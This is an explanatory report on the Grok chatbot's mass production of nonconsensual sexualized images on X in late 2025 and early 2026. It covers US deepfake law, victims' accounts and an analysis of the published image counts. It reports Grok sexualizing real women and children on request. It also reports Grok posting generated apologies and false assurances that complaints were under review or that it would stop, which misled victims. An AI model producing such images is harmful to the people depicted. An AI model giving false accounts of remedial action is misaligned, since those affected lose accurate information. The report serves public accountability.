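# The Grok sexualized-image controversy and the Senate's passage of the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026

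## X, Grok and the law on sexual deepfakes before December 2025

From late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X had its chatbot, Grok, turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images, which Grok posted publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates of at least 1.8 million such images of women. On 13 January 2026 the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the bill's sponsor cited Grok on the Senate floor. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

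X is the former Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022, and X Corp. is the company that runs it. Grok comes from xAI, an AI company that Musk founded in 2023. xAI bought X Corp. in March 2025, so from then on the chatbot and the network had the same owner. (xAI has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

Grok launched in November 2023 as a text chatbot, and Musk marketed it as more likely than its rivals to answer "spicy" questions. People can use it through its own app, its website, or a public account on X, @Grok. According to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*, X added public answers in 2025, so that when a user mentions the account in a post, Grok replies underneath, where anyone can read the answer.

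A sexual deepfake is a realistic image or video, made or altered by software, that shows a real person in a sexual way. It is nonconsensual if that person did not agree to it. One way to make a sexual deepfake is nudification, in which software alters a photograph of a clothed person to make them appear undressed. Most counts of Grok's output use a wider category, the sexualized image, which includes nudity and people shown in underwear or swimwear. The difference matters because US law mostly depends on whether an image shows nudity. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a person under 18, including some AI-generated imagery.

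### How people made sexual deepfakes before Grok

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its history in December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens of nude pictures of famous women with a face-swap model. Face-swapping software learns a person's face from many pictures, then lays it over a performer's face in existing pornography. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) explains that the tools of that period required real technical skill, so few people made deepfakes, and those who did mostly targeted female celebrities.

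People learned to make sexual deepfakes on online forums. Reddit's r/deepfakes had more than 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018. Many of its members moved to MrDeepFakes, a site that hosted videos, ran technical help boards and let customers commission new material. MrDeepFakes had over 650,000 users by the time it shut down in May 2025. According to its closing notice, a "critical service provider" had withdrawn service.

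Meanwhile, apps were making it possible to create sexual deepfakes without technical skill. DeepNude, an early nudification app, had over 95,000 active users in 2019, though it could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. Later, the developers of image generators such as Stable Diffusion let anyone download and modify them. Ding and colleagues put the number of "deepfake" variants on public model-sharing sites at almost 35,000, most of them sexual. Making such a variant takes as few as 20 photographs of the target, while commercial nudification websites need only one. An audit of 20 of these websites, which Cui and colleagues summarize, found that customers only had to upload a picture and click.

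When a single photograph is enough to make a sexual deepfake, anyone with a social media profile is a possible target. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from a request board on the forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026, and found that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of the increase is probably due to the choice of site, since much of the earlier research studied MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrity targets, and the 4chan board has no such rule. But the increase is also consistent with the tools having become able to work from a single photograph.

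Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 nudification services in September 2023, a figure Ding and colleagues cite. The services found customers through advertisements on mainstream social media and referral links on Reddit and X.

But those visitors were spread over dozens of sites, and each of them had to find a site, upload a picture, often pay, and then share the result elsewhere before anyone else saw it. Search engines, app stores, web hosts and payment processors could each block that process. X, which claims hundreds of millions of monthly users, removed nearly all of those steps once Grok could edit pictures, because the photographs and the audience were already on the platform. Ding and colleagues point out that a chatbot that posts its pictures straight into the comments both creates and distributes them, which had usually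 required separate technologies.

### Grok's image tools to November 2025

Grok could not generate images until 14 August 2024, when xAI released Grok-2 with Flux, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. A reporter for The Verge got it to depict named politicians, celebrities and acts of terrorism; it refused only a request for a naked woman. In December 2024 xAI replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora, which was more photorealistic. Aurora still had few restrictions on depicting real people, and it also would not produce nudes.

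In March 2025 xAI added image editing, which got less attention but mattered most for what came later. Users could upload a photo, describe a change and get back an altered version. A generator that works only from written descriptions can depict famous people whose faces were in its training data, but an editor can alter a photo of anyone, including a classmate or a neighbor.

Requests for Grok to undress women in photos appeared on X within about two months. Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, noticed them, and Maiberg (2025) reported the practice on 6 May in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*. According to Newcombe's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, Grok rejected requests for full nudity but answered less explicit ones in the thread with a picture of the woman in lingerie or a bikini, or occasionally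 with a link to a separate chat that held the picture. Only dozens of users made such requests, and the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya.

Grok began refusing such requests after the press coverage, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. By the end of May 2025, the misuse was public knowledge, including that Grok replied publicly and that a rule about nudity didn't stop swimwear images. Some kind of fix was in place, but it did not last. Around the turn of the year, the Digital Camera World writer who covered the new wave of misuse at first thought the headlines were old.

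xAI deliberately went further toward sexual content on 28 July 2025, when it released Grok Imagine, which makes images and six-second video clips with sound and included a setting called "spicy". PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) found that early users had slight trouble generating nudity, though some succeeded, and that nobody outside the company could say which safeguards the tool had. *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds* (Hawkinson, 2025) reported that the tool produced nude images of the singer for Jess Weatherbed of The Verge, whose request did not mention nudity. Deepfakes of Swift had already flooded social media in early 2024.

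One journalist's test shows that a failure is possible, not how common it is. Weatherbed's comparison with competitors is stronger evidence. Google's and OpenAI's video generators had safeguards against both sexual content and celebrity deepfakes, so xAI was departing from its competitors' practice. RAINN, the largest US organization against sexual violence, quoted the test in *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, its warning about the new mode. RAINN wrote that any user could make nude images this way, but according to Hawkinson, only paying users could use the tool.

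404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) argued that the January scandal continued years of similar abuse on the platform. The record from May 2025 onward supports that argument as it applies to Grok.

### US law at the end of 2025

Victims first gained a federal right to sue over the disclosure of intimate images on 1 October 2022, when 15 U.S.C. 6851 took effect. *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022), a Congressional Research Service paper, describes it as the first federal law against the unauthorized spread of private intimate images of both adults and children.

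Under the section, a person shown in an intimate image can sue in federal court anyone who discloses it without their consent, either knowing that they did not consent or recklessly disregarding whether they did. A winning plaintiff recovers either actual damages or a flat $150,000, plus legal costs, and the judge can order the defendant to stop displaying the image. Consent to the making of an image does not count as consent to its distribution. To qualify as intimate, the image must show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or adult female nipple, or certain sexual acts.

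It is unclear whether the statute covers forged images. The statute does not mention them, and it defines the person who can sue as someone whose body "appears in whole or in part" in the image. A nudified photograph adds fake nudity to a real person's face, so a defendant could argue that the naked body shown is not the plaintiff's. The Congressional Research Service, in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), called the question "not settled".

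The statute at the center of that paper deals with forgeries by name. The U.S. Congress, in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), created a crime and a removal duty, and President Trump signed both into law on 19 May 2025. The crime took effect at once. It covers anyone who knowingly publishes online a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person, meaning an intimate image that software has made or altered and that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove all of the following:

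- the person did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the image shows a minor, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The offense does not cover material that counts as child pornography under older federal law, which prosecutors use to charge those cases.

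The crime has two limits that are relevant to Grok. It covers publishing a forgery, so making one and keeping it is not an offense under this Act. Its definition of "intimate" comes from the 2022 statute, so an edit that puts a woman in a bikini would usually not qualify, even if she finds it degrading.

The removal duty applies to sites and apps, such as X, that serve the public and mainly carry what their users post. The person shown, or a representative, sends a signed written request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Congress gave platforms a year to set up the process, so the duty began only on 19 May 2026, and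 no federal removal deadline bound X while the Grok images were spreading in December 2025 and January 2026.

The Act's removal provisions use the term "intimate visual depictions" but omit "digital forgery". The Congressional Research Service warned that a court might read the omission as deliberate and exclude forgeries. The reading that includes them looks stronger, since the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

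State law was broader and less uniform. Ding and colleagues counted 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes, in 44 states, in May 2026, so the total at the end of 2025 may have been lower. The great majority apply to the individuals who make, solicit or spread the images. Only five, all from 2024 or 2025, expressly cover technology companies, and these differ a lot. California requires social media platforms to give users a way to report such images. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards.

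Any suit against a platform must also overcome Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for content that someone else supplied. The law does not protect a service from liability for content it helped create. The Congressional Research Service, in *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that courts had not yet decided whether a service helps create its AI system's output.

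At the end of 2025, if a man posted a real nude photograph of a former girlfriend without her consent, she could sue him in federal court for $150,000 under the 2022 statute. If he posted a convincing forgery instead, a federal prosecutor could charge him and state law might offer her a remedy, but no federal statute clearly gave her a right to sue. The Take It Down Act did not give her one because it left enforcement to prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission. The DEFIANCE Act, still before the U.S. Congress, would add digital forgeries to the 2022 statute.

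## How Grok's image editing worked on X and how its misuse spread

Most of the misuse happened in replies to people's photos. Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo on X of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw from her notifications that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed the chatbot would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026).

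### The path of an edit

A photograph had to be on X for Grok to edit it, but users could post photographs of other people. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies AI policy at Stanford, told PBS that this put even people without an X account at risk. Some users uploaded photos from elsewhere just to ask Grok for a bikini version, according to PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026).

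The stranger then replied to the photo, mentioned @Grok and typed a short request in everyday language, which took no technical skill. When Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests on 2 January, it found Grok carrying out plainly worded ones, although X and xAI later blamed "adversarial users" who got around their safeguards. *Elon Musk ex Ashley St. Clair says she's considering legal action* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, as saying that people had to be "pretty creative, pretty devious" to get risky content out of other mainstream models. Until 8 January, people could edit images through @Grok without a paid subscription.

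Grok then made the new picture with Grok Imagine. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated the product under Canadian privacy law and found, in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), that Grok Imagine kept a person's face closer to the original photo than the previous model, Aurora, had. A sexual deepfake humiliates its target partly because other people recognize her, so a closer likeness made misuse more harmful.

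Finally, Grok's account posted the picture as a public reply under the original photo, whereas a customer of a nudification website would have to share it separately. Pictures made in Grok's own app, on its website or in the private chat inside X stayed private unless the user shared a link. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* described women coming across the images while scrolling through their mentions.

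Even some people who made sexual deepfakes disliked the publicity. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* quoted one who complained that requests under women's posts would ruin Grok for making deepfakes and wanted people to keep such requests in private groups.

xAI added a second way to edit images on 23 and 24 December, when it put an "Edit Image" button on X pictures, including other people's. Users pressed and held a picture on a phone, or clicked the button on the web, and typed the change they wanted. 80 Level's *Twitter/X Now Lets Anyone AI-Edit Your Images, And There's No Opting Out* (2025) pointed out that users previously had to download the picture and upload it to a separate generator. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), the button was on by default, nobody could opt out, and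 X did not notify people when someone edited their pictures. Some users suggested posting pictures as GIFs, which did not get the button but looked worse.

Accounts of the button differ on where the edits went and when the feature launched. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the edits were posted as replies, while the Privacy Commissioner found that the button sent users to Grok's website, where they could download the result or post it on X. If the Commissioner is right, the button removed the effort of making an edit but, unlike @Grok, did not publish it automatically. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dated the feature to 29 December, which must be too late, since PiunikaWeb had described it on 25 December.

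### From the edit button to Musk's posts

Many of the first complaints about the button came from artists who did not want strangers altering their work. But in posts from 24 December that Creative Bloq collected, users were already warning each other not to upload photos of real people. The next day, Musk promoted the feature with a video of a user adding two children to a photo of a couple.

Over the following days, more and more users asked for sexualized edits. It is unclear who started the trend. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, traced it to adult-content creators who had Grok sexualize their own pictures as marketing. PetaPixel traced it to edits of famous people and said Musk had set it off.

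Users were already misusing Grok when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. On 28 December, a user asked Grok for a picture of two young girls in sexualized clothing, and Grok made and posted it. X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner that it opened its crisis protocol that day and began working with xAI on the problem.

Musk brought the trend a much larger audience. Along with the bikini picture, he shared one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it, and Conger and colleagues found that interest in Grok's image editing rose sharply that day. Grok's account posted about 14 times as many images in the nine days from 31 December as in the nine days before. The edit button had been available for most of that earlier period, so it probably does not explain the increase by itself. Musk's posts are a more likely cause, though the trend was already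 growing and nobody can separate the two effects. If X Corp.'s dates are right, Musk, who owned both companies, was publicizing bikini edits while X was treating their misuse as a crisis.

By 2 January, Reuters and other international outlets were covering the story. Reuters found several cases in which Grok had made sexualized images of children. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group The Midas Project, told Reuters that his group and others had warned xAI in August 2025 that its image generator was close to being a nudification tool.

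### Grok's "apology" and the companies' first responses

Much of the early coverage reported that Grok had apologized. The @Grok account had posted a message expressing deep regret for the 28 December image of the two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. The message called the image "a failure in safeguards" and a possible violation of US CSAM law. The Privacy Commissioner dates the message to 28 December, probably giving the date of the image instead, but the copy in IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* is dated 1 January.

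In another reply, the account wrote that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". According to Futurism, it was replying to a user who had spent days reporting the images to Grok. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted the reply as a sign that Grok was looking for solutions.

Neither message was a statement by xAI. Grok runs on a language model, which produces text that plausibly follows what a user has written, so a user who asks for an apology will usually get one. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) reported that Grok produced the message of regret at a user's request and that xAI did not post it. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticized several large news organizations for headlines that treated such text as an admission.

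Orland (2026), in *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*, found that on the night of 1 January the account that had posted the apology also dismissed the complaints, calling the image "just pixels" and suggesting that anyone upset should log off. A language model can produce either statement depending on the request, so the apology meant much less than one from a company spokesperson, who would have to explain contradicting it within a day.

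The claim about urgent fixes in Grok's reply may have been partly true. X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that they began searching for violating images on 28 December. But the reply was not evidence of that work, and by the companies' account they did not block @Grok from making sexualized edits of real people until 8 January.

When reporters asked xAI for comment, they got an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". On 2 January, Musk posted laughing emojis in response to AI edits that showed famous people, including himself, in bikinis. When a user compared their feed to a bar full of women in bikinis, he replied with another laughing emoji.

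Musk's tone changed on 3 January, when he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's Safety account wrote that X removes illegal content such as CSAM, permanently suspends the accounts responsible, and works with law enforcement where necessary. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) described the post as X's first official response after nearly a week of backlash. X did not apologize or announce any change to Grok.

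Both warnings put the responsibility on users and covered only illegal content. US federal law does not usually treat a bikini edit of an adult as an intimate image, so the threat of punishment did not clearly apply to the most typical requests. Indicator noted that the Safety account's statement focused on CSAM, although many countries also ban nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of adults.

On 6 January, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that X had seen its highest engagement ever over four days that month, but he did not mention the images. Musk wrote or reshared at least 30 posts about Grok's growth and features on 7 and 8 January, and one about the abuse, according to a count by Indicator. On 8 January, X began limiting @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers.

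### People who asked X to stop

Yukari tried to protest on X, but her complaint was public, like the original photo, and it drew copycats who asked Grok for more explicit pictures of her. She told Reuters that she wanted to hide and felt "shame for a body that is not even mine".

Ashley St. Clair had a similar experience. She is a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, though Musk has questioned his paternity. A friend alerted her to the images, and she began posting about them on 4 January, according to The American Bazaar. In the first post she saw, a user had asked Grok to put her in a bikini. She replied to Grok that she did not consent.

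The Grok account answered that it would not produce any more such images of her. But other users kept asking, and St. Clair said Grok then made "countless more", many of them more explicit. Some came from a photograph taken when she was 14. In one picture of her as an adult, she could see her toddler's backpack in the background. St. Clair, who is Jewish, also alleged that other images put swastikas on her clothing, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

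St. Clair repeatedly asked X to take the pictures down. The Daily Beast reported on a thread in which she asked for the removal of an image based on a childhood photo, and Grok repeatedly posted apologies and said her case was under urgent review. Like the apology of 1 January, these replies were generated text. They gave her the impression that someone was handling her complaint, though she had no evidence that anyone at X had read it.

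St. Clair also made private requests, and says xAI still failed to remove the material, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), which covered the lawsuit she filed on 15 January. She says X stopped her from earning money from her posts after she spoke out. Several other women contacted her with similar stories, and she told Nolan that the abuse was driving women out of public debate.

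Reast reported that in late 2025 men began asking Grok to edit images of Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, by changing her hair color or clothes. Dixon found this mocking but ignored it. In the first week of January the requests turned sexual. eNCA's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* quoted her as saying that someone had "hijacked your digital body". She thought restricting Grok would not be enough and called for educating boys, because she saw the problem as a human one.

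### What the Internet Watch Foundation found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds and classifies CSAM and reports it to law enforcement. In early January, members of the public were reporting images to the charity that Grok had made of children. *Illegal child abuse material generated by X's artificial intelligence Grok* (Carroll, 2026) states that none of these images had met the UK's legal threshold for CSAM.

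On 7 January, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) announced that it had found images its analysts judged criminal under UK law. The IWF's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) described sexualized and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, where users boasted of having made them with Grok Imagine. Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) noted that the analysts had found nothing clearly illegal among the pictures Grok had made on X.

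The imagery's legal classification is more certain than its link to Grok. Ngaire Alexander, who heads the IWF's hotline, said only that the imagery "appears to have been created" with the tool. The published reports rely on the users' own claims and the analysts' assessment, and mention no technical trace connecting the files to xAI. MLex's *X's Grok linked to child sexual imagery, Internet Watch Foundation says* (2026) reports that people later used the material to make more extreme content.

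If the users told the truth, Grok Imagine could produce worse material than anything the IWF had seen from the public @Grok account. Images made in the app or on the website did not automatically appear in a thread, so outsiders were much less likely to notice them.

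## How many sexualized images Grok made

The published counts of Grok's images cover only those the @Grok account posted on X, since most others stayed private. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for a breakdown of harmful deepfakes, xAI said it could not reliably produce one for the app and website.

The broadest estimate for Grok's public account is about three million sexualized images in 11 days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, published it on 22 January 2026, nine days after the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act. On the day of the vote, only smaller samples and counts covering short periods were available.

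### Counts made before the vote

In its ten-minute review on 2 January, Reuters found 102 requests for Grok to edit someone into a bikini. Grok fully complied with at least 21 and partly complied with seven more, or at least 27% in total. Unlike the larger counts, the review gives a success rate, but ten minutes is too short to represent a week, and Reuters said it could not determine the full scale. Most of the requests also disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so researchers who collected posts days later probably missed some. A sample of about 500 posts collected at Trinity College Dublin illustrates how people used Grok but cannot give a total either.

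AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published a much larger sample on 5 January. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected about 20,000 images that @Grok generated from 25 December to 1 January, without filtering by content. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to assess each image, including whether it showed a person and what that person was wearing. In 53% of the images, someone was in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions, but a check of that size could miss an error of up to ten percentage points.

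Most of the people shown were probably not famous, since Gemini identified a public figure in only 6% of the pictures. The median apparent age it estimated was 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men.

Bouchaud separately collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. So about 93% of all the mentions were replies to someone else's post. That fits the accounts of women who found strangers requesting edits under their photos, but the evidence is indirect because the mentions also included ordinary questions. Bouchaud estimated that at least a quarter asked for an image, and the people who did may have behaved differently from those asking questions.

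*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a later policy brief also from AI Forensics, omits some of these qualifications. It describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images, which contradicts Bouchaud's figure. It also says that 83% of requesters appeared male, which Bouchaud could estimate only from the 30% of profile pictures that showed a face and the 27% of usernames that contained a first name.

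Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, analyzed the images that @Grok posted over 24 hours from 5 to 6 January and identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying, or roughly 160,000 in total. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story from 7 January, also reports Oh's calculation that 85% of Grok's images overall were sexualized.

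The same story compares Grok with the other top five websites for such content, which "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour". That could be the total for all five sites or the average for each. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* takes it as the total, which would mean Grok produced about 85 times as much as the five combined. If each site averaged 79, Grok produced about 17 times their combined output. Grok was far ahead on either reading, but the larger ratio is uncertain. Grok's figure also includes images that were only suggestive, so the two figures may not count the same kind of image.

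In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organization, examined requests made to Grok during one hour on 7 January. It sorted 1,625 of them by the gender of the person pictured, and 72% concerned women. Of the requests about women, 98% were sexualized, compared with 66% of those about men, which more often aimed to ridicule. CIR found the posts by searching for keywords, so these percentages describe the abusive requests it was looking for, not all requests to Grok. CIR's count of requests for that hour is a minimum, because X limits how much data outsiders can collect.

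### The estimates of 22 January

When the Senate voted on 13 January, it had been reported that half of one sample showed people in minimal attire and that Grok was posting thousands of sexualized images an hour, but no total was available. The estimates in the millions, which the Privacy Commissioner and others later repeated, came out after the vote and so cannot have influenced it.

One estimate came from Conger and colleagues at The New York Times. They used data from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X, which showed that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. To estimate how many were sexualized, the reporters ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual. People then checked a selection by hand. At least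 41% of the 525,000 were sexualized images of women, which gives an estimate of about 1.8 million when applied to the 4.4 million total.

With 525,000 images, sampling error is negligible if the images were typical. The calculation assumes that the proportion was about the same on 31 December and 8 January, which the analysis did not cover.

CCDH worked from a smaller sample but a wider definition. It took 20,000 images at random from those Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH called a photorealistic image sexualized if it met any of these conditions:

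- it showed a person in a sexual position, angle or situation;
- it showed a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing;
- it showed sexual fluids.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's figures. An AI classifier marked 12,995 of the 20,000 images (65%) as sexualized. CCDH applied that share to its estimated total of 4.6 million images, which gives about 3 million. The published result, 3,002,712, implies a total nearer 4.62 million. The average over the 11 days was about 190 sexualized images a minute.

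Sampling error makes the last digits of 3,002,712 meaningless but has little effect on the rounded figure of 3 million. For 12,995 out of 20,000, the error is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or 30,000 images. Mistakes by the classifier could affect the estimate more. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity site, reported that CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and that its F1 score was 95%. An F1 score combines the share of flagged images that really were sexualized with the share of sexualized images that the model flagged.

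The score does not show which kind of mistake was more common. If the model caught every sexualized image, an F1 score of 95% would mean that nearly 10% of the images it flagged were false alarms, and the true total would be about 2.7 million. If it raised no false alarms, it missed nearly 10% of the sexualized images, and the total would be about 3.3 million. Both estimates assume that the model did as well on the sample as in CCDH's test.

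| Count | Period | Material | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 10 minutes on 2 January | 102 requests for bikini edits | Grok complied fully or partly with at least 28 | 2 January |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 images | 53% showed someone in minimal attire | 5 January |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Images posted by @Grok | About 6,700 sexualized images an hour | 7 January |
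| CIR | One hour on 7 January | 1,625 requests found by keyword | 72% concerned women | After 9 January |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images, scaled to 4.4 million | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women | 22 January |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images, scaled to 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children | 22 January |

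### Why 41% and 65% do not conflict

The New York Times's estimate of 1.8 million is a minimum and covers only images of women. CCDH's estimate of 3 million covers men, women and children. Its definition of sexualized images included anyone in swimwear, whereas a model that classifies pictures as sexual or not may not flag an ordinary swimsuit. The two estimates cover largely the same pictures, so adding them together would count many pictures twice.

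Comparing only images of women removes most of the gap between the two estimates. According to an article on the news site Newswav, almost two million of CCDH's three million images showed women, which is about 43% of everything Grok posted in the period. The share in the AI Forensics sample is also 43% (81% of 53%). The other roughly one million images in CCDH's estimate presumably show mostly men.

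The close agreement is partly luck, since the three groups used different definitions and AI Forensics mostly covered an earlier week. But they also used different classifiers, so a fault in one classifier is unlikely to explain the agreement. The agreement also makes CCDH's legal dispute with Musk less of a concern. Musk sued the group in 2023 over data it had collected from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the estimates came out.

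Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the other estimates. If 6,700 images an hour were 85% of the output, Grok posted about 190,000 images that day, while the New York Times total averages 490,000 a day. Oh may have captured only part of what Grok posted, in which case the hourly figure is too low and the 85% may not apply to the images Oh missed.

The proportion also changed quickly, so rates from the first week of January do not represent the rest of the month. By 13 and 14 January, after X had begun restricting the tool, AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in less than 10% of the images it sampled.

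Conger and colleagues compared Grok with MrDeepFakes, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people. In nine days, Grok posted about 40 times as many sexualized images of women as MrDeepFakes had videos. This compares volume, not the harm each item caused, because a pornographic video and a bikini picture are not equivalent.

### Images of children

CCDH's estimate for children is much less certain than its overall total, because it depends on only 101 images. Each image in the sample stands for about 231 images on X, and 101 times 231 is about 23,300. (The published figure is 23,338.)

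Another random sample of the same size could easily have contained 85 or 115 such images. The usual 95% range for a small count is roughly the count plus or minus twice its square root, which here gives about 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 on X.

The classifier could also have made errors. The 101 images are about one in 200 of the sample, so a model that wrongly flagged one image in 200 could have produced a similar number without any real cases. CCDH guarded against this by checking every flagged image of a child by hand, according to Red Hot Cyber, and by counting only people who were "clearly under the age of 18", according to Newswav. But checking flagged images would not find any that the model missed, and a 17-year-old in an edited photo may look like an adult. The remaining error therefore probably makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out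 cartoon images, which CCDH counted separately at about 9,900.

AI Forensics' best-known figure for children is 2%, the share of the 20,000 images that Gemini classified as showing someone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud reviewed these images, about 400 in all, by hand and found 30 that showed young or very young women or girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's rate.

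A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. CCDH also counted sexual poses, which would raise its figure, and most of its sample dates from after Musk's bikini posts of 31 December. The two studies may also have distinguished children from young adults differently.

Some of the children in the AI Forensics sample looked younger than five. Most of the other examples involved teenagers, the large majority of them girls, who had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request to Grok. Other users then asked in the comments for sexual or degrading versions. CCDH found a similar case, in which someone used Grok to turn a girl's before-school selfie into a picture of her in a bikini.

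That picture was still on X on 15 January, as were 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample. Engadget reported that anyone with an image's direct web address could still open it after X removed the post.

### What nobody counted

None of these studies measured consent. The totals include any pictures that adult-content creators had Grok make of themselves, as well as edits that strangers requested. CCDH could not tell the two apart because it looked at the finished images, not the requests.

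CCDH also could not separate edits of real photos from pictures of invented people in its estimate, so some of the three million images may not be sexual deepfakes. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) nevertheless calls them all deepfakes in its headline, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada did the same when summarizing the estimate.

It was also not established how revealing the original photos were. If a woman posts a picture of herself at the beach and someone asks Grok to change the background, the result counts as sexualized under CCDH's definition, even though Grok did not undress her. But posting a revealing photo does not imply consent to sexualized edits. Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, told Bloomberg that some users treated her pictures as permission to sexualize her in ways she had not agreed to. She told Grok in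 a post that she did not consent, but it made no difference.

The number of people affected is also unknown. Bouchaud found that about 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images in the AI Forensics sample, but no study estimated how many different people appeared in them. Users could edit one photo many times, as Yukari and St. Clair both found, so there could be far fewer victims than images.

The most important missing figure for the DEFIANCE Act is the number of images that met the legal definition of an intimate image. An ordinary bikini picture usually does not meet it, but all the large counts put bikinis and nudity in the same category, so they cannot show how many people could have sued. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes examples that the charity considered criminal but gives no total.

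Grok's app and website may account for many of the most explicit images. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It described material made with Grok Imagine outside X as vastly more explicit than what @Grok posted. But the conversations are not a random sample of what people made, so they cannot show how common such images were.

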